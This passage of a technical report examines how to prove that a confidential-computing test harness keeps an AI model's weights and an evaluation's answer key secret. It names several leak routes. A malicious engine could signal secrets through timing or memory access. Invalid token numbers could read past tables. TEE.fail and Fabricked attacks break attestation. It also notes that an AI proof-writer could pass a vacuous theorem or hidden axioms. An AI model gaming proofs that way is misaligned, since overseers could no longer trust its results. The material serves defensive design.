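OTRO uses an older design, square-root ORAM. It stores the entries in a secret random order together with some dummy entries. To look something up, the program first scans a short list of recently used entries, the stash. If the entry is not there, the program reads it from its secret position and adds it to the stash. Otherwise, it reads an unused dummy. Either way, the host sees one read from a position that the program has not used before. When the stash is full, the program must reshuffle everything. This tokenizer is 114 times slower than an unprotected one with the reshuffling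 included, and 3.6 times slower without it.

Because a tokenizer never changes its tables, Lee and colleagues can keep tokenization from having to wait for reshuffling. Their program keeps several copies of the tables in different secret orders, 29 of them for Llama 3.1, and reshuffles used copies in the background. It also tokenizes one part of a long prompt while the GPU processes the part before it. The copies take up about 1.6 GB.

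The tests used TDX with an H100. For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the first token took about twice as long with protection as without it when the prompt had 2,000 words. At 100,000 words, it arrived 2 to 4 per cent sooner with protection. Part of that gain comes from overlapping tokenization with GPU work, which an unprotected tokenizer could do too. For the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the protected version never became as fast as the unprotected one, because the GPU processed prompts faster than the program could reshuffle the tables.

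The host still learns the length of the prompt, which can narrow down what the prompt is. In a collection of 20,000 real prompts, knowing the length in bytes left, on average, as much uncertainty as choosing among about 47 equally likely prompts. Knowing the number of lookups would have reduced this to about three, so OTRO pads that number. A test harness also has to pad the prompts themselves, as the rules for the 1,000-question test already require.

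Speed matters much less for such a test than for a commercial service. With the 16-byte entries that OTRO uses, Llama 3.1's vocabulary and merge table take up about 6.5 MB. Scanning both in full for every lookup, at 100 GB per second, would add about 100 seconds for 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each. Padding the number of lookups would add more time, but the delay would be acceptable in a test that runs for half an hour.

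The solution that adds the least overhead is to take the tokenizer out of the enclave. The tester can tokenize the questions on its own computer, pad them and send the token numbers encrypted. The developer must share the vocabulary for this, but Gao and colleagues note that most developers, including OpenAI, do not treat their tokenizers as secret. The harness must then check that every number is within the vocabulary, because a malicious tester could otherwise send an invalid number that makes the engine read past the end of the embedding table. If the tester is entitled to the model's written answers, as in the 2026 trial, it can also detokenize them.

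### Secure designs and secure code

Lee and colleagues prove on paper that a host cannot feasibly distinguish two runs with the same number of table lookups. The proof covers which table entries the program reads, but not the rest of the tokenizer, which is not constant-time. The loop that joins characters can still reveal each word's length and token count. The program also branches on secret data when it compares the entry it has found with the one it is searching for. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this branch and say that a branch-free comparison would fix it.

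TENNOR, by Qu and colleagues, is a similar case for sparse activation, although it speeds up training rather than inference. Its speed-up is measured against Path ORAM, so it does not show how much slower TENNOR is than unprotected training. The proof covers the algorithm's memory accesses but not timing or power consumption, and it treats the positions of non-zero inputs as public. If each input position stands for a word, those positions reveal which words a text contains. Qu and colleagues found that closing this leak by processing every input position, zero or not, added at most 0.07 per cent to the running time.

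In both cases the proof covers the design, so it would not catch a programming mistake or a branch that the compiler reintroduced. Unlike some cryptographic routines, none of the language-model defences described here has a machine-checked proof of its code.

Measurement can find some of the mistakes that a proof on paper misses. SNPeek, the toolkit by Zhang and colleagues, records page accesses, cache activity and, optionally, ciphertexts and performance counters from unmodified programs on SEV-SNP. It then trains statistical models to guess the secret, and measures a leak by how much the recording improves the guess. If all four letters are equally likely, a host guesses k₁ correctly 25 per cent of the time without a recording. If it succeeds 40 per cent of the time with one, the leak gives it an advantage of 15 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used SNPeek to find leaks in software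 that Google uses to compute private statistics. An advantage of zero would be weaker evidence of safety than a positive advantage is of a leak, since another observer might extract more from the same recording.

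## Can proofs reach the size of real inference code?

The harness for the 1,000-question test has eight lines, but one of them calls an inference engine that may have hundreds of thousands. According to LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025), the serving program SGLang had nearly 300,000 lines of Python by December 2025. Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), a commercial valuation of vLLM, counts 785,645 lines of Python, but does not make clear whether that includes 256,108 lines of tests.

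The serving program runs on PyTorch, a library for computing with tables of numbers. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* counts 920,576 lines of C, C++ and GPU code in PyTorch, excluding its Python code, its tests and all third-party libraries. OpenNN makes a competing library and benefits if PyTorch looks large, but it lists the directories it counted, so others can repeat the count.

| Code | Size | Evidence that it keeps secrets |
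|---|---|---|
| Largest program verified with Moat | 575 machine instructions | Automatic proof |
| seL4 | 8,830 lines of C | Machine-checked proof |
| OpenSSL | 425,953 LLVM instructions | Automatic label checking |
| Mini-SGLang | About 5,000 lines of Python | None |
| SGLang | Nearly 300,000 lines of Python | None |
| vLLM | 785,645 lines of Python, perhaps including tests | None |
| PyTorch, native code only | 920,576 lines | None |

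The units differ, since one line of C usually becomes several LLVM instructions, but PyTorch's native code alone is still about 100 times as large as seL4.

Label checking has reached much larger programs than full proofs because it is mostly automatic, whereas a full proof requires people to work out what each function does and which facts stay true as it runs. But label checking proves less, since it doesn't account for what a declassified number means. The checker by Nuzzo and colleagues works on LLVM code, but vLLM and SGLang are mostly Python. Checking the Python interpreter instead would not help much, because the interpreter treats the serving program as data and its labels would give no useful information about the weights or questions.

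### The cost of a full proof

The seL4 project is the best guide to the cost of a full proof, because Murray and colleagues recorded theirs in detail. Their noninterference proof has 27,756 lines, about three for every line of C. It took 51 person-months:

- 2 to add a scheduler that keeps partitions (groups of programs isolated from each other) apart;
- 23 to remove choices that the kernel's specification had left open;
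- 26 for the noninterference proof itself.

The middle item may also be a problem for inference engines. If a specification leaves a choice open and the code could make that choice based on a secret, the secret may leak. GPU arithmetic also leaves the order of additions open, so an engine may need a lot of redesign before the proof can start.

The 51 person-months were in addition to 25 person-years for the earlier proof that the code follows its specification and 10 person-months for a proof that programs cannot change data without permission. The total is about 30 person-years, or 3.4 for every 1,000 lines of C. At the same rate, PyTorch's native code would take about 3,100 person-years. This estimate is crude, because effort need not grow in proportion to code size, but it suggests that nobody will verify PyTorch this way.

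Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues wrote roughly five lines of proof for each line of code in the Ironclad applications, whereas seL4's correctness proof alone needed more than 20. They used a language whose built-in automated solver filled in many of the steps.

Inference code also changes constantly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (vLLM, 2026) reports 1,918 merged changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. A proof assistant can automatically check whether an old proof still works after a change, but someone has to repair it if it doesn't. The parties to a test can avoid these repairs by agreeing on one version, which the enclave's measurement specifies anyway. But they would then miss later security fixes, and a new model may need code that the old version lacks.

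### Confining an engine that nobody has verified

One way to avoid these costs is to verify only the code that controls what leaves the enclave. In the method Sinha and colleagues used for data analysis, an unverified application can write outside the enclave only through a small library. For the test, the small trusted part would contain the release gate, the answer key and the running total. It would pass each question to the engine and mark any reply other than one of the four letters as wrong.

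A proof of the trusted part and of the barrier around it would then establish that the gate policy holds for any engine, including vLLM or a developer's secret code. Even a malicious engine could influence only the score, so a run would explicitly release at most 9.97 bits.

The barrier could be a set of checks inserted by the compiler, as in Sinha and colleagues' design. Their verifier examines machine code, so a supplier who compiles a library with their compiler can deliver it without the source. This might have helped in the 2026 trial, where Google kept part of the engine hidden. The verifier could run inside the enclave, so the tester would learn only whether the hidden code passed. But the verifier handles x86 instructions, not GPU code.

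A verified kernel could provide the barrier instead. Murray and colleagues explain that one seL4 partition can contain an entire Linux system and its applications. The engine could run in that partition and the gate in another, with only two channels permitted between them, one for questions and one for answers. Python programs could run this way without being recompiled. The existing proof holds for a single ARM processor with devices barred from reading memory directly. GPUs normally read memory this way, so a new proof would be necessary.

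Using a GPU also creates a second way for secrets to get out. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes several paths for data between a confidential virtual machine and an Nvidia H100, including paths for commands, bulk data and error reports, each with its own format. An engine that can write to any of them without encryption can send secrets to the host without using the gate. The trusted part must therefore include either the code that encrypts the data on each path or a small program that checks everything sent to the GPU.

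Confinement does not cover timing or memory addresses, so a malicious engine could still signal the answer key to the host through its memory accesses. Confinement therefore defends well against bugs in an honest engine and against secrets copied into messages, but poorly when the developer writes the engine and controls the host.

### Writing a small engine

To cover memory addresses as well, the parties could write a new engine that is small enough to verify. Mini-SGLang, LMSYS's rewrite of SGLang's main functions, suggests that a capable engine can be short. It has about 5,000 lines of Python, fewer than seL4 has in C. When LMSYS sent 1,000 requests to a 32-billion-parameter model on four H200 GPUs, Mini-SGLang was almost as fast as SGLang.

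The commands LMSYS published for this comparison turn off the reuse of earlier results in both programs, which makes it more relevant to the test, since the harness has to turn off most of this reuse to stop timing leaks. But the 5,000 lines don't include the code that does most of the arithmetic. Mini-SGLang uses the external libraries FlashAttention-3 and FlashInfer for attention.

An engine for the test could be even simpler. Mini-SGLang includes a web server, a tokenizer and a scheduler for requests that arrive at unpredictable times. The harness needs none of these if the tester tokenizes the questions and the engine processes them in a fixed order. Some features that make ordinary servers faster work less well in an enclave. Park and Thans found that SGLang's way of compiling the model made it slower on confidential GPUs, and that splitting long prompts into chunks added rounds of encrypted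 communication.

The engine's main loop would be:

```
x := embed(tokens)
for l = 1 to L
    x := layer(W[l], x)
answer := choose(W, x)
```

L is the number of layers, W[l] holds the weights of layer l, and x holds the intermediate results. A proof about one layer can cover a model of any depth. It has to show that some function f gives the layer's leakage trace from public facts alone:

there is a function f such that, for all W[l] and x of the agreed shape: trace(layer(W[l], x)) = f(l, shape)

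Two runs with different secrets have the same trace before the loop, provided that `embed` reads the whole table. If their traces match after l layers, layer l + 1 adds f(l + 1, shape) to both, so the traces still match. By induction, they match after L layers, whether L is 32 or 80. The contents of x can differ completely between the runs. If a model alternates between two kinds of layer, each kind needs its own proof, and their order is part of the public shape.

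Inside a layer, matrix products are easy to verify because they consist of loops with public limits. Attention needs more care, because it turns scores into proportions by finding the largest score, subtracting it from every score and taking exponentials. Ordinary code for finding the largest score branches on secret numbers, and many library exponential functions read a table at a secret position. The small engine would use a branch-free maximum and calculate exponentials with a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions.

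The proof must also show that the engine satisfies its contract with the harness, which here requires each layer to write only to x and its own working memory.

A dedicated engine could run on the main processor, which would remove the GPU and its software from the trusted base. A dense model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. If prompts are at most 500 tokens long, the whole test comes to 500,000 tokens and about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would take a little over two hours on a server that sustains a trillion operations per second. It would cost $29 at the price Schnabl and colleagues measured for an enclave without a GPU, although they used a compressed model and optimised software.

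This works because the model answers with a single letter. The test would take far longer if the model first wrote out long reasoning. Even with single-letter answers, a dense model with 400 billion parameters would need more than four days. A large model that reasons before answering would probably need a GPU.

The score also describes the weights as run by the small engine, which may not be quite the system that customers use. Developers tune their own engines closely to their models, and a new engine will round numbers differently and may lack some features. The parties could measure the difference by running both engines on public questions.

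### A language in which leaks cannot be written

A small engine needs new proofs whenever someone adds another kind of layer. A restricted programming language could avoid that. Suppose that a language has only these features:

- tables of numbers whose sizes are public;
- loops whose limits come from those sizes;
- arithmetic on table entries;
- table positions calculated only from loop counters;
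- an operation that picks one of two values without branching.

A programmer can write a dense layer in this language but not the direct lookup `E[t]`, because the language does not allow a secret such as `t` to be used as an index. The program has to scan all of `E` instead. One proof, by induction on program structure, shows that the addresses and branches of every program in the language depend only on public sizes. The developer could therefore add new layers without writing new proofs. The layers could even stay secret, because a checker inside the enclave could confirm that they use only the permitted features.

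Cryptographers already use a language of this kind. FaCT, which Cauligi and colleagues presented in 2019, lets programmers mark data as secret and write ordinary-looking branches on it. Its compiler converts these branches into code that always does the same work and rejects programs it cannot convert safely.

*Verified Tensor-Program Optimization via High-Level Scheduling Rewrites* (Amanda Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language, built inside the proof assistant Coq, for calculations on tables of numbers. A programmer starts with a simple definition of the calculation and makes it faster step by step, for example by reordering loops, and Coq checks that each step preserves the result. In 2024 the group added a verified compiler that turns these programs into loops. The theorems cover correctness but not secrecy. Still, the language fixes every loop and table position in advance,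 which makes it a good starting point for a proof about memory addresses.

The language's theorem covers only source programs, so the parties must also check the compiled code in case the compiler has added a branch. They can check each compilation separately. If the compiler records which source loop each output loop came from, the checker only has to confirm that corresponding loops have the same limits and that no memory address depends on secret data. This is much easier than verifying the compiler, which may be very large.

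Full verification of an industrial compiler for neural networks is still some way off. *TensorRight* (Arora et al., 2025) checks the rules that Google's XLA compiler uses to simplify calculations. It proved 115 of 175 rules correct for tensors of any size. Again, the proofs cover whether the results are correct, not whether the program leaks secrets.

The timing of code generation in current engines is also a problem. As *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) explains, vLLM defines its simpler layers in PyTorch and leaves a compiler to produce optimised code, and Mini-SGLang compiles some kernels only when it needs them. If compilation happens after the enclave starts, the measurement covers the compiler but not the code it produces, so the parties would have to compile everything beforehand and put the results in the enclave image.

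The restrictions rule out every optimisation that uses the data to decide which work to skip, such as running only the selected experts. The compiler also has to generate code that runs nearly as fast as hand-written kernels, or the test will take longer.

### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems may be able to write proofs that would take people too long. Having AI write proofs is safer than having it write unverified code, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Most research so far has been on proofs that a program computes the right result. The main verification systems are Verus, for Rust programs; Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier; and the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

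Four evaluations give an idea of progress. *AutoVerus*, by Yang and colleagues, asked a system to prove short Rust functions correct. *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, by Bursuc and colleagues (2025), gave models only a specification and asked for both the program and its proof. Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested their tool *Rango* on theorems from existing Rocq projects. *VeruSAGE* (2025), by another team led by Yang, asked for missing proofs from eight verified Rust systems, which makes it the closest of the four to real systems work.

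| Evaluation | Tasks | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVerus | 150 short functions, Verus | Over 90% |
| Vericoding | 3,029 specifications, Dafny | 82% |
| Vericoding | 2,334 specifications, Verus | 44% |
| Vericoding | 7,141 specifications, Lean | 27% |
| Rango | Theorems from open-source projects, Rocq | 32% |
| VeruSAGE | 849 proofs from eight systems, Verus | Over 80% |

These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates probably understate what current models can do. The rates are also hard to compare because both the tasks and the languages differ. In VeruSAGE, for example, people had already designed the software, written its specification and divided the work into separate proofs. Completing 80 per cent of such proofs automatically would save a lot of labour, but it doesn't show that a system can plan the whole verification of a new engine.

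None of the four evaluations measures proofs of noninterference. Self-composition can turn noninterference into an ordinary claim about a longer program, so the skills they test should carry over to some extent. Success in pure mathematics is weaker evidence, because a mathematical theorem usually has a short, settled statement, while a program proof depends on thousands of definitions that change with the code.

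People would still have to check that the theorem states the property they want. A model could prove noninterference under the assumption that the two runs have identical secrets, and the checker would accept this useless result. The model could also add an axiom or leave a gap marked as assumed, although proof assistants can list these automatically.

Some decisions can't be settled by proof. Murray and colleagues discovered that deleting an object in seL4 could reveal whether another partition still used it. They had to either change the kernel or restrict how people configure it, and they chose the restriction. Similar choices in the test affect what each party may learn, so the developer and tester have to make them.

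AI-written proofs would help most with a small engine or a restricted language, where the theorem is short and the code is regular. They could also reduce maintenance work, because a model could repair the proof after each code change.

### GPU kernels and closed libraries

GPU kernels need different proofs because thousands of threads run at once. Most research on verifying these kernels concerns data races, in which two threads access the same memory location at the same time and at least one writes to it. The result can then depend on which thread is faster.

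*GPUVerify*, which Betts, Chong and colleagues presented in 2012, proves automatically that a kernel has no data races. It uses a solver to check whether two arbitrary threads can conflict. If no pair can, the kernel has no races, however many threads it uses. The tool also proves that threads that have to wait for each other do so at the same point in the program. Betts and colleagues tried it on 163 kernels from public and commercial sources and verified many of them.

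Freedom from races helps the test by removing one cause of unpredictable results, but a kernel without races can still look up a table entry at a secret position. To rule that out, a proof needs a leakage trace designed for GPUs. GPU threads run in groups, typically of 32. If threads in a group take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after the other, which takes longer. The GPU also combines a group's memory accesses when their addresses are close together, so the running time can depend on how spread out the addresses are. The trace would therefore have to record branches and addresses for whole groups.

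*Honeycomb* (Mai and colleagues, 2023), which Gu and colleagues mention, comes closer to confinement. It analyses GPU programs when they are loaded and rejects any that might access memory they are not allowed to use. The prototype ran on AMD GPUs. A check like this could extend the barrier around an unverified engine to its GPU code, but it would not cover timing.

Much of the software for Nvidia GPUs is closed. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) lists vLLM, PyTorch, FlashAttention-3 and the kernel language Triton as open source in one vLLM installation, and Nvidia's CUDA toolkit and matrix library cuBLASLt as proprietary. Nvidia states in its driver documentation that confidential computing works only with the open version of its kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. According to Gu and colleagues, the CUDA runtime, the GPU's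 firmware and the rest of the driver are closed.

A verifier could in principle examine a closed library's machine code without its source. This is difficult for GPU code because Nvidia documents an intermediate language, PTX, much more fully than the instructions its GPUs actually run. Nvidia's closed assembler translates PTX into those instructions, so a proof about PTX applies to the final code only if the assembler translates it correctly. A proof about the final code itself needs a model of instructions that outsiders have largely had to work out.

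The parties could replace cuBLASLt with open kernels written in Triton, probably losing some speed, but the closed assembler and firmware would remain. AMD's equivalent software, ROCm and hipBLASLt, is open source. But both GPU-based trials relied on Nvidia's confidential mode, so switching to AMD would also require comparable hardware protection. Otherwise, Nvidia would have to verify its own libraries and publish evidence that outsiders can check.

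### Two plans for the test

The next table compares two plans for the 1,000-question test. One confines an ordinary vLLM engine on a GPU, and the other uses a small engine on the main processor. In both, the tester tokenizes the questions before encrypting them.

| Component | Confined vLLM | Small engine |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate, answer key and total | Proved | Proved |
| Encrypted channels to the parties | Proved | Proved |
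| Barrier around the engine | Proved | Replaced by a proof that the engine writes only to its own memory |
| Loading of the weights | Unproved, behind the barrier | Proved |
| Scheduling and cache management | Unproved, behind the barrier | Replaced by fixed loops, proved |
| The model's layers | Unproved, behind the barrier | Proved, including addresses and branches |
| GPU kernels and libraries | Unproved | Not used |
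| GPU driver and firmware | Unproved, and trusted to encrypt data | Not used |
| Operating system | Unproved, behind the barrier if a verified kernel provides it | Unproved, unless the engine runs without one |
| Time taken by each instruction | Not covered | Assumed independent of secrets |

The unproved code in vLLM is complicated as well as long. *Inside vLLM* describes a scheduler that decides which requests run next and a cache manager that often tracks hundreds of thousands of blocks of GPU memory. Both can behave differently depending on the prompt. The small engine avoids this by giving every question the same amount of memory and processing them in numerical order.

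At seL4's rate of 3.4 person-years per 1,000 lines, the gate, the channels and the barrier would take roughly 7 person-years if they come to 2,000 lines, and a small engine of 5,000 lines would take about 17. The noninterference work alone took less than half a person-year per 1,000 lines for seL4, but a new project may not match that rate. Murray and colleagues could work with a simple specification only because the earlier correctness proof already connected it to the code, and they estimate that this reduced the effort about tenfold.

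The estimate for the engine is probably too high, because a kernel is full of pointers and shared data structures, whereas the engine is mostly loops with public limits. If an automatic tool like ct-verif could verify the engine's addresses and branches, people would mainly have to write proofs for the gate, the channels and the engine's use of memory.

The parties could also put the small engine behind the barrier, so that the two proofs cover different failures. If a mistake in the engine's proof let a bug through, the gate would still limit the explicit output to one score. A sound proof of the engine would cover the memory addresses that the gate cannot hide.

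## What must hold outside the program for its proof to count?

Suppose that the parties choose the small engine and that someone completes every proof in the plan. The result is a theorem about the text of a program. The tester has to trust a particular machine in someone else's data centre, and the theorem applies to that machine only if six further claims are true:

| Claim | What people have proved | What the parties still take on trust |
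|---|---|---|
| The theorem expresses what the parties want | Nothing, since this is a matter of judgement | Their own reading of the theorem and the policy |
| The machine code behaves like the source code | This, for some programs and some compilers | The compiler, in most other cases |
| The enclave runs that machine code | That equal measurements mean equal programs, for models of enclave hardware | The build process and the hash function |
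| The host can affect the program only through its inputs | This, for models of the hardware and for a few small monitors | That the real processor matches the model |
| The host sees no more than the view in the theorem | This, for the contents of memory, but rarely for caches | The rest of the processor's behaviour |
| The attestation comes from genuine, intact hardware | Nothing | The manufacturer, its keys and the physical safety of the machine |

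### Proofs about enclave hardware

Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, define an idealised enclave machine, the Trusted Abstract Platform (TAP). It has registers, memory, a cache and a handful of operations, such as launching, entering, pausing and destroying an enclave. The attacker controls all the software outside the enclave and can use these operations in any order, as often as it likes. Machine-checked proofs establish three properties of TAP:

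- **Measurement:** enclaves with equal measurements start in the same state, and they behave identically if they receive the same inputs.
- **Integrity:** the attacker can influence an enclave only through the inputs that the enclave reads.
- **Confidentiality:** if two enclaves with different secrets give the attacker the same permitted observations, the attacker's own state is the same in both cases.

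These properties depend on details such as where the host places each part of an enclave in physical memory. If the host could put two of the harness's variables in the same place, each update to `total` might overwrite k₁, even though the harness's measurement was correct. TAP therefore blocks the launch of any enclave whose private addresses overlap in physical memory.

The three properties don't stop the host from running an enclave many times. Subramanyan and colleagues leave that protection to the user, who can refuse to send secrets to a second copy.

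A proof about TAP, an idealised machine, applies to a real processor only if the processor behaves like TAP. The team modelled SGX and Sanctum, a research processor from MIT, and proved that every operation on either model corresponds to something TAP can do. For Sanctum, the result covers an attacker who also observes the cache and the page tables, because Sanctum gives each enclave its own section of the cache and keeps the enclave's page tables out of the host's reach. For SGX, the result covers only an attacker who observes neither.

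The models cover only a single core and single-threaded enclaves, and they treat the memory chips as trusted. The SGX model follows Intel's programming manual and takes memory encryption and attestation as axioms, so the proof does not show that the chip behaves as the manual describes. Intel has verified models of its own, but *Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) found no formal connection between those models and the SGX implementation. Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability in that implementation.

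TAP also assumes that each piece of physical memory belongs to one enclave, so ten enclaves serving the same language model would need ten copies of the weights. Cerberus, by Lee and colleagues, adds two operations. `Snapshot` freezes an enclave's memory, and `Clone` creates a new enclave that reads the frozen memory and keeps its own changes private. Each enclave may share only one snapshot. This keeps the proof manageable because any memory an enclave can read belongs either to the enclave itself or to its snapshot. With any number of shared regions, the solver would have to check every possible owner.

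Lee and colleagues proved that the three properties still hold against an attacker who sees only memory contents. The shared snapshot is not secret from the clones, so a harness would have to load the test questions after cloning. The host may also clone an enclave whenever it likes. In the theorem, this is equivalent to launching a second enclave and feeding it the same inputs. That is harmless for secrecy in general, but it can let the host exceed a query budget, so a harness that may release only ten scores needs a counter that all its clones share.

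### Monitors and kernels proved down to their code

Komodo replaces SGX's enclave instructions with a small, verified program called a monitor. The monitor runs on an Arm processor with more privilege than the operating system, and it creates, measures and protects enclaves. Komodo proves that the monitor's assembly code follows a specification, and that the specification enforces noninterference even when the operating system colludes with a malicious enclave. Four axioms permit the release of specific information, such as why an enclave stopped and which spare memory pages it used.

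Komodo closes one channel that reveals memory addresses because, unlike SGX, it doesn't let the operating system cause page faults in an enclave and watch where they occur. The proof doesn't cover caches. Ferraiuolo and colleagues trust the processor, the boot loader, the assembler, the linker and their verification tools. Their prototype restricts enclaves to one core and can prove an enclave's identity only to other enclaves on the same machine. The team left remote attestation to a trusted enclave that it had not yet built.

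Later projects removed some of these limits. Nelson and colleagues (2019) built Serval, a toolkit that turns a description of a processor's instructions into an automatic verifier. They ported Komodo to RISC-V and proved noninterference for the compiled machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. Their method requires every monitor operation to finish within a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues (2022) verified a prototype of the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines in Arm's architecture, including its behaviour on several cores at once. VeriSMo, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), runs inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine, with more privilege than the guest's operating system, and provides services such as storing keys and checking code. While verifying it, they found a confidentiality requirement that was missing from AMD's own design for such modules.

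seL4 has a different job in the plans for the test. A monitor protects the enclave from the host, whereas seL4 would run inside the enclave and keep the engine away from the release gate.

| System | What people proved | Trusted or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Confidentiality and integrity of enclaves, down to assembly code | Processor, boot loader, assembler, linker; caches; multi-core enclaves |
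| Serval's port of Komodo | Noninterference for RISC-V machine code | Processor, verifier and solver; timing |
| Arm firmware prototype | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines, on several cores | Processor; side channels |
| VeriSMo | Correct behaviour and secure information flow for a module written in Rust | AMD's processor and firmware; the compiler; bugs in the guest's Linux |
| seL4 | Noninterference between partitions, for 8,830 lines of C | Compiler, 450 lines of assembly, boot code; devices that access memory directly; timing |

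Even within its scope, a proof like seL4's covers only what the hardware model contains. Murray and colleagues give the example of a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave a secret in those registers for the next to read, and the proof might still succeed because the model doesn't include them. A GPU holds far more state outside the model.

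seL4 also has a known timing channel. The kernel cannot switch partitions in the middle of most system calls, so a program that makes a call just before its time runs out delays the next partition slightly. A malicious engine could use such delays to signal to another partition. Refusing system calls near the end of each time slice would close the channel, at some cost in speed.

### Joining a platform theorem to a program theorem

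Platform proofs don't cover leaks through the program's own output, such as Copy's, so the program's theorem must rule them out. Lee and colleagues classify these leaks as program bugs, and Ferraiuolo and colleagues likewise don't try to prove that enclaves use Komodo correctly.

Let obs(s) be everything that the platform is allowed to reveal during a run from the starting state s, and let host(s) be what the host ends up with. The two theorems are:

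- Program: if s₁ ~ s₂, then obs(s₁) = obs(s₂).
- Platform: if obs(s₁) = obs(s₂), then host(s₁) = host(s₂).

As with the two claims of a hardware–software contract, together they imply that the host learns nothing about the secrets. The platform's other two properties justify the program theorem's assumptions. Integrity allows the theorem to treat each read from outside memory as an arbitrary value and ignore everything else the host does. Measurement ensures that the enclave runs the program the theorem describes.

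The argument works only if obs means the same thing in the program and platform theorems. For a constant-time harness, obs is the leakage trace of addresses and branches, so the platform theorem would have to show that the host learns nothing more, whatever it does with the cache. The TAP result for SGX does not show this because its attacker does not observe the cache, so the link between the two theorems remains an assumption.

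The combination becomes much weaker for the set-up in the 2026 trial, a full Linux guest with a GPU. It breaks in three places:

- **The platform model doesn't fit.** TAP describes a single-threaded program that is completely determined by its inputs. A confidential virtual machine has several processors, changes its own page tables and receives interrupts from the host.
- **The program is no longer the harness.** The measured program now includes Linux, which has tens of millions of lines and can write to any of the harness's memory. A bug in any driver could change `total` or copy out the answer key, so the harness's proof holds only if Linux leaves the harness alone.
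- **The GPU is outside the enclave in the model.** TAP treats everything outside as hostile. Sending decrypted weights to a hostile GPU would break confidentiality immediately, so the parties need a separate theorem that the GPU protects its memory and that the driver encrypts everything on the way there.

A verified kernel under Linux would repair the second break by isolating the harness from Linux. VeriSMo repairs a smaller part of it by protecting keys stored in the module from a compromised Linux. For the GPU, none of the platform proofs described here offers a replacement.

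### When the hardware premise is false

A recent attack shows what happens when a claim about the hardware is false. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign a report for any measurement. The tester would find a valid signature and the expected measurement, then send its questions to a program that publishes them.

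Fabricked, published in 2026, is an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. It lets a malicious host read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the host can read the answer key even when the correct harness is running.

Neither attack reveals a mistake in any proof about the harness, and the theorem still correctly describes how the harness behaves when it runs undisturbed. But after TEE.fail, the tester can no longer conclude that its questions went to the harness, and after Fabricked, it can't conclude that the harness ran undisturbed or that the harness's memory stayed private. Either attack removes all the practical protection that the proof was supposed to give the tester.

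Subramanyan and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot tamper with memory chips, and Intel and AMD also exclude such physical attacks from their guarantees. The exclusion matters most when the developer owns the machine, as in the 2026 trial. Running the test in a data centre run by a third party that both sides accept would protect against tampering by the developer, but both sides would then have to trust the third party's staff. Manufacturers can fix some other flaws in firmware. The attestation report usually includes the firmware version, so a party can refuse to send secrets to a machine with outdated firmware.

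### From source code to measurement

Most proofs are about source code, but the measurement is the processor's hash of the enclave image. A compiler first turns the source into machine code, and a build tool then packs that code into the image together with libraries and settings.

As with constant-time code, one can either use a compiler proved to preserve the property or check the finished machine code. A third option is a tool that proves, for one compilation, that the output matches the source. Sewell, Myreen and Klein used this approach in 2013 to extend seL4's correctness proof to compiled Arm code, apart from the hand-written assembly.

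Reproducible builds do not replace these remedies. They show that nobody has swapped the image, but if a bug or back door in the compiler corrupts the image, every party's build will have the same flaw.

A build that needs private signing keys, as in the 2026 trial, can still be reproducible if it produces the unsigned files before attaching the signatures. Outsiders can then rebuild the unsigned files, add the published signatures and compute the same measurement without the keys.

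The image also contains settings that the proof depends on. A proof that a harness is secure with one thread does not cover the same harness with eight, and a debugging option can add an output that the proof does not cover. The parties should put these settings inside the measured image and have the harness ignore any that the host supplies later.

### What a distrustful party has to check

Murray and colleagues list three reasons why published security proofs fail in practice: the proof contains a logical error, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the property is too weak or doesn't mean what people thought. A computer can catch most logical errors, but someone has to read the assumptions and the property to find the other two problems.

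seL4's proof is in Isabelle, where every step has to pass through a small core program. A sceptic can also export the complete proof and run it through independent checkers. Proofs that rely on automated solvers usually offer less protection, because the solver is large and often returns only a verdict. For Komodo and TAP, an error in the solver Z3 could make a false claim pass. Running a second solver reduces this risk. The Cerberus team wrote its claims to files in a standard format that several solvers accept, and for one property this proved necessary, because Z3 got stuck where another solver, CVC4, did not.

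Re-running a proof takes little time, but it may become harder as the proof ages. The TAP proofs take a little over four minutes and the Cerberus proofs about 54. Microsoft's *Project Komodo*, the public repository for the Komodo proof, is read-only and no longer maintained, so anyone who wants to repeat that check may need old versions of the tools.

Reading takes longer, but a party can skip the proof itself. The TAP project has about 4,800 lines of models and 4,300 lines of proof. A reader has to understand the models, because they define the machine and the attacker, and can leave the rest to the checker. For the 1,000-question test, the tester's list would be:

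1. **The theorem's statement**, with every definition it uses. The tester should confirm that `~` lets the weights and questions vary as they should and that the view includes everything the host can see.
2. **The declared policy**, especially what may pass the release gate and how often.
3. **The axioms**, which a proof assistant can list. Each one needs a reason, whether it concerns encryption, the processor or a library function.
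4. **The checker**, which the tester should run on its own computer, using the same source files that produce the measured image.

The small fragments from earlier can test the project's definition of noninterference. The definition is wrong if someone can prove Copy or Branch secure under it, and too strict if Counter fails it. Someone should also prove that at least one pair of runs with different secrets satisfies the theorem's assumptions, to show that the theorem is not vacuous.

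### Secret code

Reading the source is impossible when the developer wants to keep the engine secret. A party could still accept a theorem of this form:

for every program p: if check(p) = accept, then p satisfies the policy

Everyone can read and measure the checker, and only the checker sees p. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, built such a system for SGX. They called it CAT-SGX, and it later became known as Deflection. It works as follows:

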